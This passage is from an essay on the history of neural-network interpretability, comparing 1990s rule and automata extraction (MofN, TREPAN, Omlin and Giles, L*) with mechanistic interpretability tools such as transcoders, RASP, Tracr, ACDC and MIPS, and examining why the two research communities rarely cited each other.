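Text has no equivalent list of properties. A language model reads tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and the same token can mean different things in different sentences. GPT-2, released in 2019, reads up to 1,024 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257. Coding its text like the DNA, with one input for each possible token at each position, would take about 51 million inputs. A rule could then test whether the 14th token is "bank", but a reader would want to know whether the text is about money or rivers, and no single input would show that. *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large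 Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* raises the same problem with programs such as CORELS, which learn rules from tables of data and need someone to supply the features.

Attention creates another difficulty because SUBSET and MofN assume that each link has one fixed weight. In a transformer, an attention head recalculates for each text how much information to move from one position to another. The strength of the connection between two words is therefore a kind of activation, and it depends on the words around them. The head's own weights are fixed, but it multiplies activations together, so grouping links with similar weights, as MofN does, cannot describe the result.

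### From 3,000 links to billions

The promoter network had about 3,000 links. Many language models have billions of weights, which makes them more than 300,000 times as large.

Running time may not be the biggest obstacle. MofN's work per unit grows roughly with the cube of the number of links. In the smallest version of GPT-2, a typical neuron has 768 inputs, so MofN would need about 40 times as much work for it as for a unit linked to all 228 DNA inputs. Computers have improved by far more than that since 1993, and they can process many neurons at once.

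Reading the results would be much harder. MofN extracted nine rules from the promoter network, about one for every 330 links. At that rate, a model with a billion weights would need about three million rules, even if every assumption held, and nobody could read that many as a whole.

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability mostly avoid this problem by explaining less. A circuit covers one behaviour, and the graphs in *Circuit Tracing* each cover a single prompt. Even so, Sawant and Krejčí note that most detailed circuit analyses concern small models, narrow tasks or artificial benchmarks. Scale is therefore a problem for both fields, and it doesn't by itself explain why one ignored the other. But it does point to a difference in aims, because researchers in rule extraction usually wanted rules that covered everything a network did. They could also have narrowed their question, for example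 by giving TREPAN only one kind of input, but their networks were small enough that they seldom needed to.

### Sparse features as a replacement for units

One reply is that sparse autoencoders may restore the conditions the old methods needed. Most features in a sparse autoencoder are exactly zero for any given input, so "off" has a clear meaning again. The features' labels can supply the names that hidden units lack. The features of one layer can also serve as named inputs for rules about the next layer, so nobody has to write rules about individual tokens.

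To write such rules, researchers also need to know how features in one layer produce features in the next, which an ordinary sparse autoencoder doesn't show. A transcoder, a related tool, learns to imitate a whole layer using many features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) describes how to trace circuits through these layers from the weights. The method separates each connection into a part that depends on the input and a part that is the same for every input and closely resembles a link in a 1990s network.

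Sawant and Krejčí give an example in which one feature responds to Michael Jordan, another to sport, and the two together produce a feature for talk about basketball. This is already an extracted rule with two conditions, "if Michael Jordan and sport, then basketball". If many features combine this simply, MofN or a similar method could work on them.

There are several reasons to doubt this. A feature can be weakly or strongly active, so a threshold still discards information. Sawant and Krejčí warn that a sparse autoencoder may split one concept among several features or merge related concepts into one, and that a leading language model might need tens or hundreds of millions of features. Names for units are less useful if they are inaccurate or too numerous to check.

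Transcoders also bring back the problem of surrogates, because they learn to match a layer's output but may compute it differently. A 2025 note in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread raises this possibility about the company's own transcoders. *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* shows the problem in a toy model whose algorithm was known. The model worked in several steps, but the transcoder replaced them with a sum of single-step shortcuts that gave the same behaviour. One proposed remedy is to also train the transcoder to respond to small changes in its input as the original layer does.

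If the reply is right, the old methods became relevant to language models only after researchers could extract sparse features from these models, which they did on a large scale in 2023 and 2024. Ignoring MofN might therefore be a mistake today, even though it would have mattered little in 2020.

### What to expect if the difference is real

If this view is right, the old methods should produce rules that are inaccurate or too long to read when applied to the raw neurons of a language model, and they should do noticeably better on sparse features. If they work well on raw neurons, the failure of the three assumptions can't explain why nobody used them.

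The NLP interpretability community, mostly academics in natural language processing, studied the same kinds of networks as safety researchers, so one would expect it to have ignored rule extraction about as much.

The view also implies that any findings the two fields share should be general, such as the need to check an explanation against the network, because those don't depend on what individual units are like. Specific algorithms for turning weights into rules should rarely reappear in mechanistic interpretability.

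The difference in questions better explains why researchers didn't use the old methods than why they didn't mention them. Papers often cite related work to show how they differ from it, as *Neuron-Anchored Rule Extraction for Large Language Models via Contrastive Hierarchical Ablation* does with DeepRED and ECLAIRE. If safety researchers had considered rule extraction and decided that it didn't apply, more of their papers should say so.

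## The view that separate institutions kept the fields apart

Perhaps most safety researchers hadn't heard of rule extraction, and so couldn't have rejected it. The two fields published in different places, trained people in different programmes and relied on different funders. This separation would explain rule extraction's small influence whether or not the old papers were useful, but only if it affected what people read.

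### A community outside the universities

In *Mechanistic?*, Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) trace the history of the newer mechanistic interpretability community. Both had worked on interpretability in natural language processing (NLP), so they describe the newcomers from the point of view of people who were already in the field.

In their account, Chris Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in the Circuits series, which OpenAI researchers published between March 2020 and April 2021. At the time, most machine learning work was on image classification, and interpretability researchers mostly used saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that matter most to a classifier's answer. Many researchers had come to doubt these maps. Olah later recalled that the maps had put a senior colleague at Google off interpretability altogether, and that he wanted a name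 that would persuade such people to reconsider. He meant the name to distinguish circuits from saliency maps, and his explanation doesn't mention rule extraction as either a rival or a forerunner.

In 2021 the series continued at Anthropic, where several of the researchers had moved, and its subject changed from images to language. Studying circuits had been new in computer vision, but Saphra and Wiegreffe argue that in language it continued work already well under way. NLP researchers had been analysing the insides of language models since about 2016. They had their own workshop, BlackboxNLP, from 2018, and in 2020 the field's main conference, ACL, gave interpretability its own track.

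The newcomers mostly stayed away from these venues. Until mid-2023 they shared most of their results on forums such as LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, on Discord and Slack, and at invitation-only workshops. Some people in the safety community opposed publishing at all, because they thought the findings could help others build dangerous systems. Many NLP researchers didn't know that this community was growing. They never appeared on the forums, so its members may have assumed they weren't interested.

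The newcomers also had their own ways into the field. Many came from outside machine learning, drawn by the argument that language models could threaten humanity's survival and that understanding them would reduce the danger. A main entry point was MATS, a programme founded in 2021 that matches early-career researchers with mentors. According to *The perils of AI safety's insularity*, a late-2025 article in the AI publication Transformer, applications to MATS had risen about twentyfold in three years. MATS and ARENA, another training programme, get much of their money from a small circle of donors with ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources. The best-known of these donors, Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), had spent more than $205 million since January 2024 on groups working on advanced AI. That sum covers far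 more than interpretability, and some of it went to universities. Coefficient Giving is also Transformer's main funder.

Safety researchers had practical reasons to avoid academic publishing. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety non-profit Apollo Research, told Transformer that even the fastest conferences take about three months, which is a long time in AI. David Krueger, now a professor at the University of Montreal, wrote in 2023 that safety researchers outside universities gave him three main reasons: they already worked with everyone they wanted to talk to, they didn't know how to write machine learning papers, and they were too busy. The first reason helps explain how a community can stay isolated without meaning to, since its members have little chance of learning who else they should be talking to.

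The isolation affected what newcomers read. Saphra and Wiegreffe note that popular tutorials and guides often began their coverage of language models in 2021 or 2022. A newcomer who relied on them would have missed at least the first three years of BlackboxNLP, as well as any paper from 1993.

### Complaints about reinvention

When mechanistic interpretability papers began to appear at academic conferences, NLP researchers complained on social media that the field's authors didn't know the literature. Yonatan Belinkov, a founder of BlackboxNLP, wrote that one prominent paper on controlling language models ignored about five years of work on the same topics, including direct precedents. Jacob Andreas joked that it was the time of year "when we reinvent probing again". A probe is a small classifier that predicts a property of the text, such as a word's part of speech, from a model's activations.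 Casper made much the same criticism from inside the safety community.

Activation patching, one of the main causal tests in mechanistic interpretability, is a good example. Researchers run a model on two inputs, copy some activations from one run into the other, and see whether the answer changes. A popular guide by Neel Nanda, a leading researcher in the field, credited the method to a 2022 paper, but Saphra and Wiegreffe trace its first use on neural networks to two 2020 papers, one of which appeared at BlackboxNLP. One would expect this kind of mistake if researchers didn't follow each other's venues.

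Saphra and Wiegreffe assigned papers to the two communities by their lead authors' social ties and backgrounds, not by their methods, yet found that the methods largely matched. Both groups studied attention heads, single neurons and directions in activation space, and both debated whether a correlation was enough or an explanation needed a causal test. Different aims can't easily explain why people doing such similar work failed to cite each other, so separate institutions are a better explanation in this case.

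This view has weaker support for rule extraction than for NLP research. The NLP researchers were active at the same time as the newcomers, worked on the same models, and could object in public when someone repeated their work. None of the complaints that Saphra and Wiegreffe quote mentions rule extraction. Its best-known methods were more than 25 years old by then, and few people working on language models would have noticed if someone repeated them.

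### Where rule extraction appeared

Researchers published work on rule extraction through ordinary academic conferences and journals. Towell and Shavlik presented MofN in 1991 at NIPS, the machine learning conference now called NeurIPS. Craven and Shavlik presented a forerunner of TREPAN, *Using Sampling and Queries to Extract Rules from Trained Neural Networks*, in 1994 at ICML, another leading conference, and TREPAN itself at NIPS in 1995. Thrun's validity interval analysis and Alexander and Mozer's templates also appeared at NIPS, which hosted a workshop on rule extraction in 1996. Other papers appeared in journals such as *Connection Science* and *IEEE Transactions on Neural Networks*.

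Researchers in mechanistic interpretability now submit papers to NeurIPS and ICML, and the old NIPS proceedings are free to read online, so they had access to the earlier work. Differences in vocabulary may have made it hard to find, since a search for "circuits" or "reverse engineering" wouldn't lead to a paper about "M-of-N rules" or "knowledge-based networks". Researchers could search for the older field by name only if they already knew it existed.

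The funding also came from ordinary sources. The US Office of Naval Research, the Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation and the telephone company NYNEX supported Craven's doctoral research.

Rule-extraction researchers wrote mostly for people who had to decide whether to use a neural network. Tickle, Golea and colleagues (1997) called the lack of explanations a recognised obstacle to wider use of networks in *The truth is in there*. They worked at a research centre for neural computing in Brisbane, where much of the field's survey work originated. Towell and Shavlik wanted rules that experts in a subject could understand. Craven and Shavlik wrote *Using Neural Networks for Data Mining* for people who looked for patterns in large databases but seldom used neural networks to do it. Later work reached business schools, and a 2003 article in *Management Science* used extracted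 rules to evaluate credit risk.

These readers influenced what the field studied. A bank that has to justify refusing a loan needs a short rule that matches the network's decisions, and it has little use for a description of the hidden units. The two fields' aims may therefore have differed partly because of their institutions. Methods like TREPAN suited researchers who had to persuade doctors and banks, while researchers who feared that a model might be deceptive had good reason to look inside it.

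### Little influence on its neighbours

Rule extraction also failed to spread among the people it was meant for. Craven and Shavlik wrote in *Rule Extraction: Where Do We Go from Here?* (1999) that after nearly a decade of active research, it had not had as much impact as it should have. They thought readable descriptions of complex models were becoming more important, and they expected rule extraction to matter in data mining, machine learning and neural network research if its researchers worked on several issues they had often overlooked.

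Eleven years later, Diederich, Tickle and Geva reported much the same situation in *Quo vadis?* (2010). The field had some significant applications, but data-mining software generally didn't include rule extraction from neural networks, and a commercial breakthrough might still be some time away. The obstacles they named were a lack of evaluation techniques in experiments and a lack of larger benchmark data sets.

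A shared benchmark helps a method spread because outsiders can compare scores without reading every paper. Rule extraction had nothing comparable, so even the published fidelity scores of MofN and TREPAN on promoters can't show which method is better. Image classification did have common benchmarks, so people could judge a new method by its scores even if they had never heard of its inventors.

Both papers were by people who had worked on rule extraction for years, so their view that it deserved more influence is hardly neutral. The field was not obscure, since its main survey was widely cited, but people can cite a survey without using its methods.

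These complaints weaken the simplest version of the institutional explanation. In 1999 the people Craven and Shavlik hoped to reach worked in neighbouring fields and attended some of the same conferences. Mechanistic interpretability didn't exist yet, so separation from it can't explain why rule extraction had so little influence then. Rule extraction researchers were already struggling to spread their methods, and safety researchers were only the latest group not to adopt them.

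### When neural networks went out of fashion

Rule extraction then lost much of its subject matter. *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis* (Simard, Steinkraus and Platt, 2003) says that neural networks were extremely popular in the early 1990s but had fallen out of favour over the previous five years. It adds that in 2000 the organisers of NIPS pointed out that having "neural networks" in a paper's title was negatively correlated with acceptance. Papers about support vector machines, which separate two classes with the widest possible margin, fared better. The correlation doesn't prove that reviewers were biased, since the papers on neural networks may have been worse, but it would have discouraged researchers from choosing neural networks as a topic.

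Simard and colleagues trained a convolutional network that misread 0.4% of a standard set of handwritten digits, the best result they knew of, compared with 0.6% for the best support vector machine in their table. They thought neural network research had slowed because people believed that training a network required "arcane black magic".

Justified or not, the fashion made rule extraction less useful, because people who had stopped using neural networks had little need for a tool to explain them. Some researchers followed the fashion, and the reference list of Diederich and colleagues includes several works from 2005 to 2008 on extracting rules from support vector machines. Pedagogical methods were easy to adapt because they only need a model's answers, but MofN wasn't, because it groups the links into each unit of a network. The change therefore probably did the most harm to decompositional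 methods like MofN, which are the closest to mechanistic interpretability.

AlexNet made neural networks popular again in 2012. By then, if a doctorate takes five or six years, about two generations of students had trained since the NIPS organisers made their remark, and few of them had any reason to learn how to extract rules from a network. Researchers learn much of what they know about old work from supervisors and colleagues, so after a gap this long the work can be forgotten even when the papers are still in the library.

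Rule extraction's position between two rival camps may have made this worse. In *Neurons spike back*, Cardon, Cointet and Mazières (2018) describe the history of AI as a long conflict between researchers who trained neural networks and those who worked with symbols and logic. They collected 27,656 publications that mentioned artificial intelligence, took the 100 most cited authors, and linked those often cited in the same publications. An algorithm split the resulting citation network into two tight clusters. Rule extraction started with a neural network and ended with symbols, so it could have connected the camps, but it could also have failed to gain a secure place in either. The analysis covers only the most cited authors and doesn't show which happened. It suggests that someone who learned deep learning after 2012 might seldom have come across papers that presented their results as expert-system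 rules.

### A measurement of a different divide

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, measured the separation between AI safety and AI ethics, which is mostly concerned with present harms such as biased decisions. That divide is different from the one between mechanistic interpretability and rule extraction, so the paper is relevant here only as evidence of how insular safety research is in general.

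Roytburg and Miller used keywords and a language model to select 6,442 papers about safety or ethics from the 102,329 published at 12 conferences between 2020 and 2025. They labeled a paper as safety if it matched only safety keywords, ethics if it matched only ethics keywords, and mixed if it matched both, as 609 did. They labeled authors the same way, based on all their papers combined, and linked coauthors in a network. To keep the network manageable, they included only the 4,564 authors with at least two papers.

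In one co-authorship network of safety and ethics researchers, 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. If the authors who worked on only one subject had chosen partners from the two groups at random, the figure would have been about 50%. However, 51% of the authors in the network counted as mixed because their papers had matched keywords from both lists. Many people had therefore worked on both subjects to some degree, even though collaborations between the two groups were uncommon.

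The abstract also reports that 5% of papers make more than 85% of the connections between the groups. In the detailed results, Roytburg and Miller looked at the shortest chains of co-authors that join a safety researcher to an ethics researcher, and found that 88.1% of them pass through the best-connected 5% of authors. The figure was still 86.4% after they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random. A few well-connected people will lie on most of the chains in a network like this, whichever groups one compares.

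Their figures for how many authors can reach each other are more informative. Within five steps, 16.9% of pairs of one safety researcher and one ethics researcher were connected, compared with 21.5% when the labels were random. By this measure, the two groups are somewhat further apart than expected by chance.

Roytburg and Miller chose to measure co-authorship because it shows active collaboration, and they acknowledge that it can miss influence through reading. That limitation is important here because the question is whether safety researchers in 2023 had read the rule-extraction papers of 1993, and nobody would expect many of them to have written papers with the people who did that work. The study also leaves out preprints and forum posts, where much of the early work on mechanistic interpretability appeared, so it may miss the most isolated part of the safety community.

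### NLP researchers as a comparison

Academic NLP is a better test of this view because its researchers worked on the same kinds of models as the safety community but had university posts, peer review and established conferences. If the safety community ignored rule extraction because of its own unusual institutions, NLP researchers should have cited rule extraction more.

The history by Saphra and Wiegreffe suggests that separate institutions didn't keep the fields apart. It starts with the word vectors that became popular in 2013 and the studies of recurrent networks that followed from 2016. Where relevant, it also cites older work, going back to research on word meaning from the 2000s and a 1976 paper by Marr and Poggio on levels of explanation. But its main text doesn't mention any method for extracting rules from feedforward networks. The closest topic it covers is NLP researchers' use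 of automata theory, for which it cites work from 2018 onwards.

This is weak evidence on its own, because Saphra and Wiegreffe were explaining the meanings of a word, not reviewing every precursor of their field. Some NLP papers may also cite rule extraction without appearing in their history. A proper test would count citations in a large sample of papers from both communities. Still, *Toward Transparent AI* and Bau's history of interpretable machine learning have the same gap.

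Academic fields can also be insular. In an earlier analysis, Saphra found that more than three times as many ICML 2020 papers cited the main computer vision conference as cited any ACL conference. Mainstream machine learning researchers therefore paid relatively little attention to NLP before the safety community started working on language models.

The comparison favours a modified version of the institutional explanation. Separate forums, chat servers and training programmes help explain why safety researchers overlooked NLP, but not why NLP researchers also seem to have overlooked rule extraction. Both groups started long after rule extraction had lost most of its audience, when few people were left to tell them about it. They also studied similar networks, so the comparison can't rule out that the old methods didn't suit those networks.

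### Are the communities merging?

Mechanistic interpretability and academic NLP have grown closer. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, by 2024 many NLP researchers had begun to call their work mechanistic, partly because students and funders were looking for it. By then the word could mean a causal method, any study of a model's internals, the work of one community, or interpretability in general.

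Organisers of mechanistic interpretability meetings also invited established NLP researchers to speak. Newcomers submitted more papers to general machine learning conferences but still tended to avoid specialised NLP venues. ACL's restrictions on preprints had been one deterrent, but ACL has since relaxed them.

In late 2025, Saphra told Transformer that safety was a "super, super hot topic" in academia and that universities had no shortage of students. A reader claimed in a comment under the article that most people in MATS publish at main conferences and that the programme sponsors NeurIPS. Another said that safety programmes now recruit well beyond their original circles. Neither reader gave figures, but their claims fit the other signs that the fields are converging.

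The evidence from 2026 is mixed. Barez and colleagues define mechanistic analysis by its methods, and their definition would include causal work that NLP researchers did before the safety community arrived. Roytburg and Miller's July 2026 version of *Mind the Gap!* still describes safety and ethics as isolated from each other, but its data end in 2025 and can't show whether the gap has narrowed since.

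Closer ties with NLP would do little to increase rule extraction's influence if NLP researchers don't cite it either. Ties with neurosymbolic researchers are more promising, because they kept using some of the older work. A few signs of contact appeared in 2026, such as Sawant and Krejčí's review of both fields, but most of this contact involves methods invented since 2016.

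## The view that the influence came through automata theory

One branch of rule extraction may have influenced mechanistic interpretability. Researchers in this branch converted recurrent networks, which read a sequence one symbol at a time, into finite automata instead of lists of rules. Three people who did this in 2017 designed a programming language for transformers in 2021, and in 2023 a team at Google DeepMind used that language to build test cases for mechanistic interpretability. If the influence came this way, counting citations to MofN or TREPAN would miss it.

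### Reading an automaton from hidden states

A recurrent network has a hidden state, a list of activations that it updates after every symbol. Any information it keeps about the sequence so far has to be in that list. Giles, Miller and colleagues (1992), in *Learning and Extracting Finite State Automata with Second-Order Recurrent Neural Networks*, trained such networks on formal languages. A formal language is a set of strings defined by an exact rule, such as "no more than two 0s in a row". They trained one chosen neuron to be on after the last symbol if the string belonged to the language and off if it didn't. The languages were all regular, which means that a finite automaton can recognise them, so the researchers could compare whatever they extracted from the network with a correct answer.

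Their networks were "second-order", meaning that each weight multiplies the product of a hidden activation and an input. Only one input is on at a time, so the network in effect has one set of weights for reading a 0 and another for reading a 1. Here is a hand-built example with two neurons, s₁ and s₂, that computes parity, so it should accept a string if it contains an odd number of 1s. The function g is the logistic function from the 1990s networks described earlier.

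- After a 0, s₁ becomes g(4s₁ − 4s₂) and s₂ becomes g(4s₂ − 4s₁).
- After a 1, s₁ becomes g(4s₂ − 4s₁) and s₂ becomes g(4s₁ − 4s₂).

The network starts with s₁ = 0 and s₂ = 1, and accepts a string if s₁ ends above 0.5. Its hidden states for the shortest strings are:

| String read so far | s₁ | s₂ | Region |
|---|---|---|---|
| (nothing) | 0 | 1 | A |
| 0 | 0.02 | 0.98 | A |
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.02 | B |
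| 10 | 0.98 | 0.02 | B |
| 11 | 0.02 | 0.98 | A |

To extract an automaton, the method divides each neuron's range into q equal intervals. With q = 2, the cut is at 0.5, which gives four regions. The network starts in region A, where s₁ is low and s₂ is high, and the method tries each symbol from there. A 0 leads back to A, which adds a loop to the automaton. A 1 leads to a new region, B, which becomes a second state. From B, a 0 stays in B and a 1 returns to A, so the search ends without reaching the other two regions. In the resulting two-state automaton, a 0 leaves the state unchanged and a 1 switches it. B is the accepting state because s₁ is high there.

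This automaton is correct for strings of any length, whereas DeepRED needed 128 rules to express parity for only eight inputs. An automaton can reuse its states, which a list of if-then rules about the inputs can't do.

A real network with N neurons has qᴺ regions, although the search visits only those that the network reaches. If q is too small, one region can contain hidden states that behave differently. A q that is too large can produce an automaton with many superfluous states. A standard algorithm then merges the states that behave alike. Omlin and Giles (1996), in *Extraction of Rules from Discrete-time Recurrent Neural Networks*, looked for the smallest q whose automaton classified the whole training set correctly. They preferred small automata on the principle of Occam's razor.

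The group also tried the method on a language they didn't know. In *Extracting and Learning an Unknown Grammar with Recurrent Neural Networks*, a program generated a random ten-state automaton and labelled 1,000 strings, which the researchers used to train networks. Extraction at different values of q gave several automata. The researchers chose the small one that turned up most often across networks and settings, and it proved correct when they checked it against the program's automaton. It classified all 65,535 strings of up to 15 symbols correctly, while the trained networks got a few wrong, usually under 1%.

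An automaton can outperform the network it was extracted from. In the parity example, if the weights were 2 and −2 instead of 4 and −4, the values of the two neurons would move closer together with every symbol. After 100 symbols they would be at about 0.56 and 0.44, and a slight imbalance in the weights could then put them on the wrong side of 0.5. The automaton does not drift, because cutting at 0.5 restores a clean state at each step. Omlin and Giles found the same weakness in trained networks. Those trained on 1,000 strings misclassified 0.84% of strings of up to 15 symbols and 4.6% of strings of 100 symbols. Like MofN's rules, the automata were sometimes better than the network because they left out part of what it did.

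*Induction of Finite-State Automata Using Second-Order Recurrent Networks* (Watrous and Kuhn, 1991) also demonstrated a way to extract automata. By 2005 there was enough work for Jacobsson to publish a taxonomy and review, *Rule extraction from recurrent neural networks*. Giles was still active when deep learning arrived, and co-authored *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), which gives credit scoring and medical diagnosis as reasons to want rules. This branch therefore had fewer inactive years than the work on feedforward networks.

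### Asking the network questions

Cutting up every neuron's range is hopeless for a larger network. Fifty neurons with two intervals each already give about a quadrillion regions. Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2017), in *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples*, avoided this with L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. L* learns an automaton by putting two kinds of question to a teacher:

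- A membership query asks whether a given string belongs to the language.
- An equivalence query asks whether a proposed automaton is right. If it isn't, the teacher must supply a counterexample, a string that the automaton gets wrong.

Here the trained network is the teacher. In the parity example, L* first queries the empty string and "0", which the network rejects, and "1", which it accepts. So "1" must lead to a different state from the start state. The network then accepts "10" and rejects "11", which fills in the remaining transitions. After these five membership queries, L* submits the two-state automaton to be checked against the network.

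Membership queries only require running the network, but equivalence queries are hard because checking an automaton against a network exactly is probably intractable. Weiss and colleagues approximated the answer by building a second, rougher automaton from the network's hidden states, using Omlin and Giles's search. They compared it with the L* automaton, and whenever the two disagreed about a string, they ran the string through the network to see which was wrong. If the L* automaton was wrong, the string was a counterexample, and if the rougher one was wrong, some region of hidden states was too coarse and had to be split.

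The rough automaton starts with a single region. One early split creates many regions at once, and each later split adds only one. Weiss and colleagues say the method for the early split follows from Omlin and Giles's intervals. Every counterexample is real, because it is checked against the network. But agreement between the two automata doesn't prove that either matches the network.

The method was much faster than Omlin and Giles's original one. With a 30-second limit, it extracted small automata from networks trained on random ten-state languages, and these agreed with the networks on over 99% of strings, even strings of 1,000 symbols. Omlin and Giles's method hadn't finished on the same networks after 1,000 seconds, and its partial automata often had more than 60,000 states.

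The most striking results came from networks that seemed perfect. Weiss and colleagues trained one to recognise simple email addresses, and it classified all 40,000 training strings and all 2,000 test strings correctly. Within seconds, their method found that the network also accepted "25.net", which has no @ sign. It accepted "5x.nem" and "2hs.net" too. Testing random strings for 400 seconds found no new counterexamples. Another network had learned to check balanced parentheses from about 44,600 examples without error. Each counterexample allowed L* to handle one more level of nesting, until the method found an unbalanced string that the network accepted.

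Weiss and colleagues called such cases "annoyingly frequent" and warned against trusting results on test sets. Finding them is close to what safety researchers want from interpretability, and to the work on generating revealing inputs that Casper thought they undervalued. The method found the flaw in the email network but didn't identify the rule the network was following. Its last complete proposal had 134 states and did little better than guessing on the training strings. Weiss and colleagues suspected that no small automaton could describe what the network had learned.

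Weiss and colleagues credit Giles and his collaborators with exploring the problem extensively, cite Jacobsson's review, build on Omlin and Giles's search, and use the same small test languages as earlier extraction papers. But their account of related work covers only recurrent networks and doesn't mention Craven and Shavlik, who had put membership queries to trained feedforward networks in 1994.

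### A programming language for transformers

By 2021 transformers had replaced recurrent networks in most work on language. Automata were a good model for recurrent networks because both take one step per symbol, but they did not fit transformers, which process all the symbols at once in a fixed number of layers. In *Thinking Like Transformers*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) proposed RASP as the equivalent for transformers. It is a small programming language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer.

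Every RASP program works on sequences as long as the input, and has two main kinds of operation:

- **Elementwise operations** change each position separately, for example by adding 1 to every number. They correspond to a transformer's feedforward layers.
- **Select and aggregate** move information between positions. "Select" compares positions in pairs and marks which ones each position should look at. "Aggregate" averages the values at the marked positions. Together they correspond to an attention head.

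If the values are 10, 20 and 30, and each position selects itself and everything before it, aggregating gives the running averages 10, 15 and 20. To compute parity, every position selects the whole string and averages a sequence that has 1 wherever the symbol is 1 and 0 elsewhere. For the string 1011, the average is 0.75. Multiplying by the length, 4, gives three 1s, and a final elementwise step checks that three is odd. The automaton got the same answer by switching between two states, but the RASP program has to count everything at once because RASP has no loops that depend on the input.

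A RASP program also predicts how many layers and heads a transformer needs, because each aggregation requires an attention head in a later layer than anything it depends on. Weiss and colleagues trained transformers of the predicted sizes on eight tasks, and most reached at least 99.5% accuracy. Removing a layer often lowered accuracy sharply. On reversing a string, for example, the average fell from 99.9% to 23.1%. Sorting was an exception, apparently because the network had learned a shortcut that works when there are few different symbols.

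Some but not all of the trained transformers had attention patterns much like those in the program. The transformer that reversed strings moved the symbols as the program did but seems to have computed the string's length differently. A RASP program is therefore a hypothesis about how a transformer might do a task, and researchers still have to check it against the network.

In *Thinking Like Transformers*, Weiss and colleagues write that they were "inspired by the use of automata as an abstract computational model" for recurrent networks. They list automata extraction among the research that this abstraction made possible, citing both Omlin and Giles's 1996 paper and their own. They adopted the idea of matching an architecture with a symbolic model of computation, but they didn't carry over an algorithm, and RASP came with no way to extract a program from a trained transformer.

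There was also a personal link. The acknowledgements thank Daniel Filan, apparently the safety researcher who later interviewed Casper about reinvention.

### Models with known answers

RASP could help with a problem in mechanistic interpretability. A researcher who proposes a circuit in a language model can't check it against the right answer, because nobody knows the right answer. Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, compared this to inventing a microscope lens without ever being able to point it at a familiar object. They wrote a compiler that turns RASP programs into the weights of a working transformer. Weiss and colleagues had worked out only the layers and heads, and said that deriving the weights was beyond the scope of their paper.

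Tracr works in six steps:

1. Draw the program as a graph, with a node for each operation.
2. Work out every value that each operation could produce.
3. Translate each operation separately, elementwise ones into feedforward blocks and select-aggregate pairs into attention blocks.
4. Assign the blocks to layers so that each comes after the ones it depends on.
5. Give every variable its own dimensions in the residual stream, which no other variable can use.
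6. Write out the weight matrices.

One of their examples computes the fraction of symbols so far that are "x". For "xacx" the answers are 1, ½, ⅓ and ½. In the compiled model, a feedforward layer marks each x with a 1, and an attention head averages the marks up to the current position. Of the residual stream's 14 dimensions, 12 hold the input and the other two hold the marks and the answer. Because the location of each variable is known, researchers can check whether an interpretability tool has found it.

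The clearest use was in testing automated circuit discovery. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) introduced ACDC, an algorithm that treats a model as a graph of components connected by flows of information. As Sawant and Krejčí explain, it starts at the output and works back towards the input, removing the flows that the task doesn't need. It uses activation patching to test whether a flow matters. In language models, ACDC's results could be checked only against circuits that people had already found by hand, and it recovered most of these. Lindner and colleagues report that its developers also tested it on Tracr models, where the true circuit is known. When inactive parts were set to zero, ACDC completely recovered the circuits of the toy models.

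However, compiled models are an easy test. Each variable has its own dimensions, so these models have no superposition, which is one of the main obstacles to interpreting trained networks. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by training a projection that compresses the residual stream into fewer dimensions. The model that counts x's still worked with 6 dimensions instead of 14. A compressed sorting model was almost perfectly accurate, but it stored target positions as single numbers, where the program used a separate dimension for each position. The program no longer described the model exactly, so it could not serve as the known answer. Lindner and colleagues said that a test on compiled models should count as "a minimum bar", not as full validation.

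Others have since made larger collections. Sun and Toneva describe one with 121 RASP programs written by GPT-4, and another with 86 programs and their compiled transformers. In their own experiments, they convert compiled models into transformers whose weights are distributed like those of ordinary trained ones, which removes one difference between compiled and trained models. Some researchers have compiled other symbolic languages. *Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (2024) uses one modelled on production systems, which cognitive scientists built from if-then rules.

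Tracr explicitly builds on RASP. It is also clearly a work of mechanistic interpretability, since it adopts the view of transformers developed at Anthropic, studies superposition, and thanks Chris Olah for comments on a draft. But it cites nothing on extracting automata, and it also omits a close parallel to its own compiler. In *Constructing Deterministic Finite-State Automata in Recurrent Neural Networks* (1996), Omlin and Giles showed how to write an automaton directly into a recurrent network's weights, although their aim was to keep the states stable on long strings rather than to test interpretations.

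### Back from networks to programs

Tracr turns programs into networks, but in 2024 mechanistic interpretability researchers also began to work in the other direction, as rule extraction does. *Opening the AI black box* (Michaud, Liao and colleagues, 2024) presented MIPS, which turns recurrent networks into Python code. MIPS first searches for the smallest network that can do a task perfectly, then simplifies the weights without changing the network's behaviour. Next it groups the hidden states into clusters, which makes the network a finite state machine. Up to this point the method looks a lot like the one from 1992.

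In the last stage, MIPS tries to interpret the clusters as numbers, either strings of bits or points on a grid of integers, and searches for short formulas that connect them. When a network had learned to add binary numbers, its hidden states formed four clusters. MIPS interpreted these as two bits, the output digit and the carry, and wrote a program that adds column by column, as people do on paper. Formulas are an improvement over an automaton for some tasks. For a running sum, an automaton would need a separate state for every possible total, while MIPS needs only one line that adds the new number to the old total.

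MIPS solved 32 of 62 tasks, including running parity. GPT-4 Turbo, which saw only examples of inputs and outputs, solved 30, but MIPS solved 13 that GPT-4 Turbo didn't. Michaud and colleagues had left out any task that their networks couldn't learn perfectly, so the score measures extraction, not learning. They attribute the failures mainly to hidden states too noisy to sort into clean clusters and to networks that stored information as continuous quantities, as happened in the task of finding the most common number in a list.

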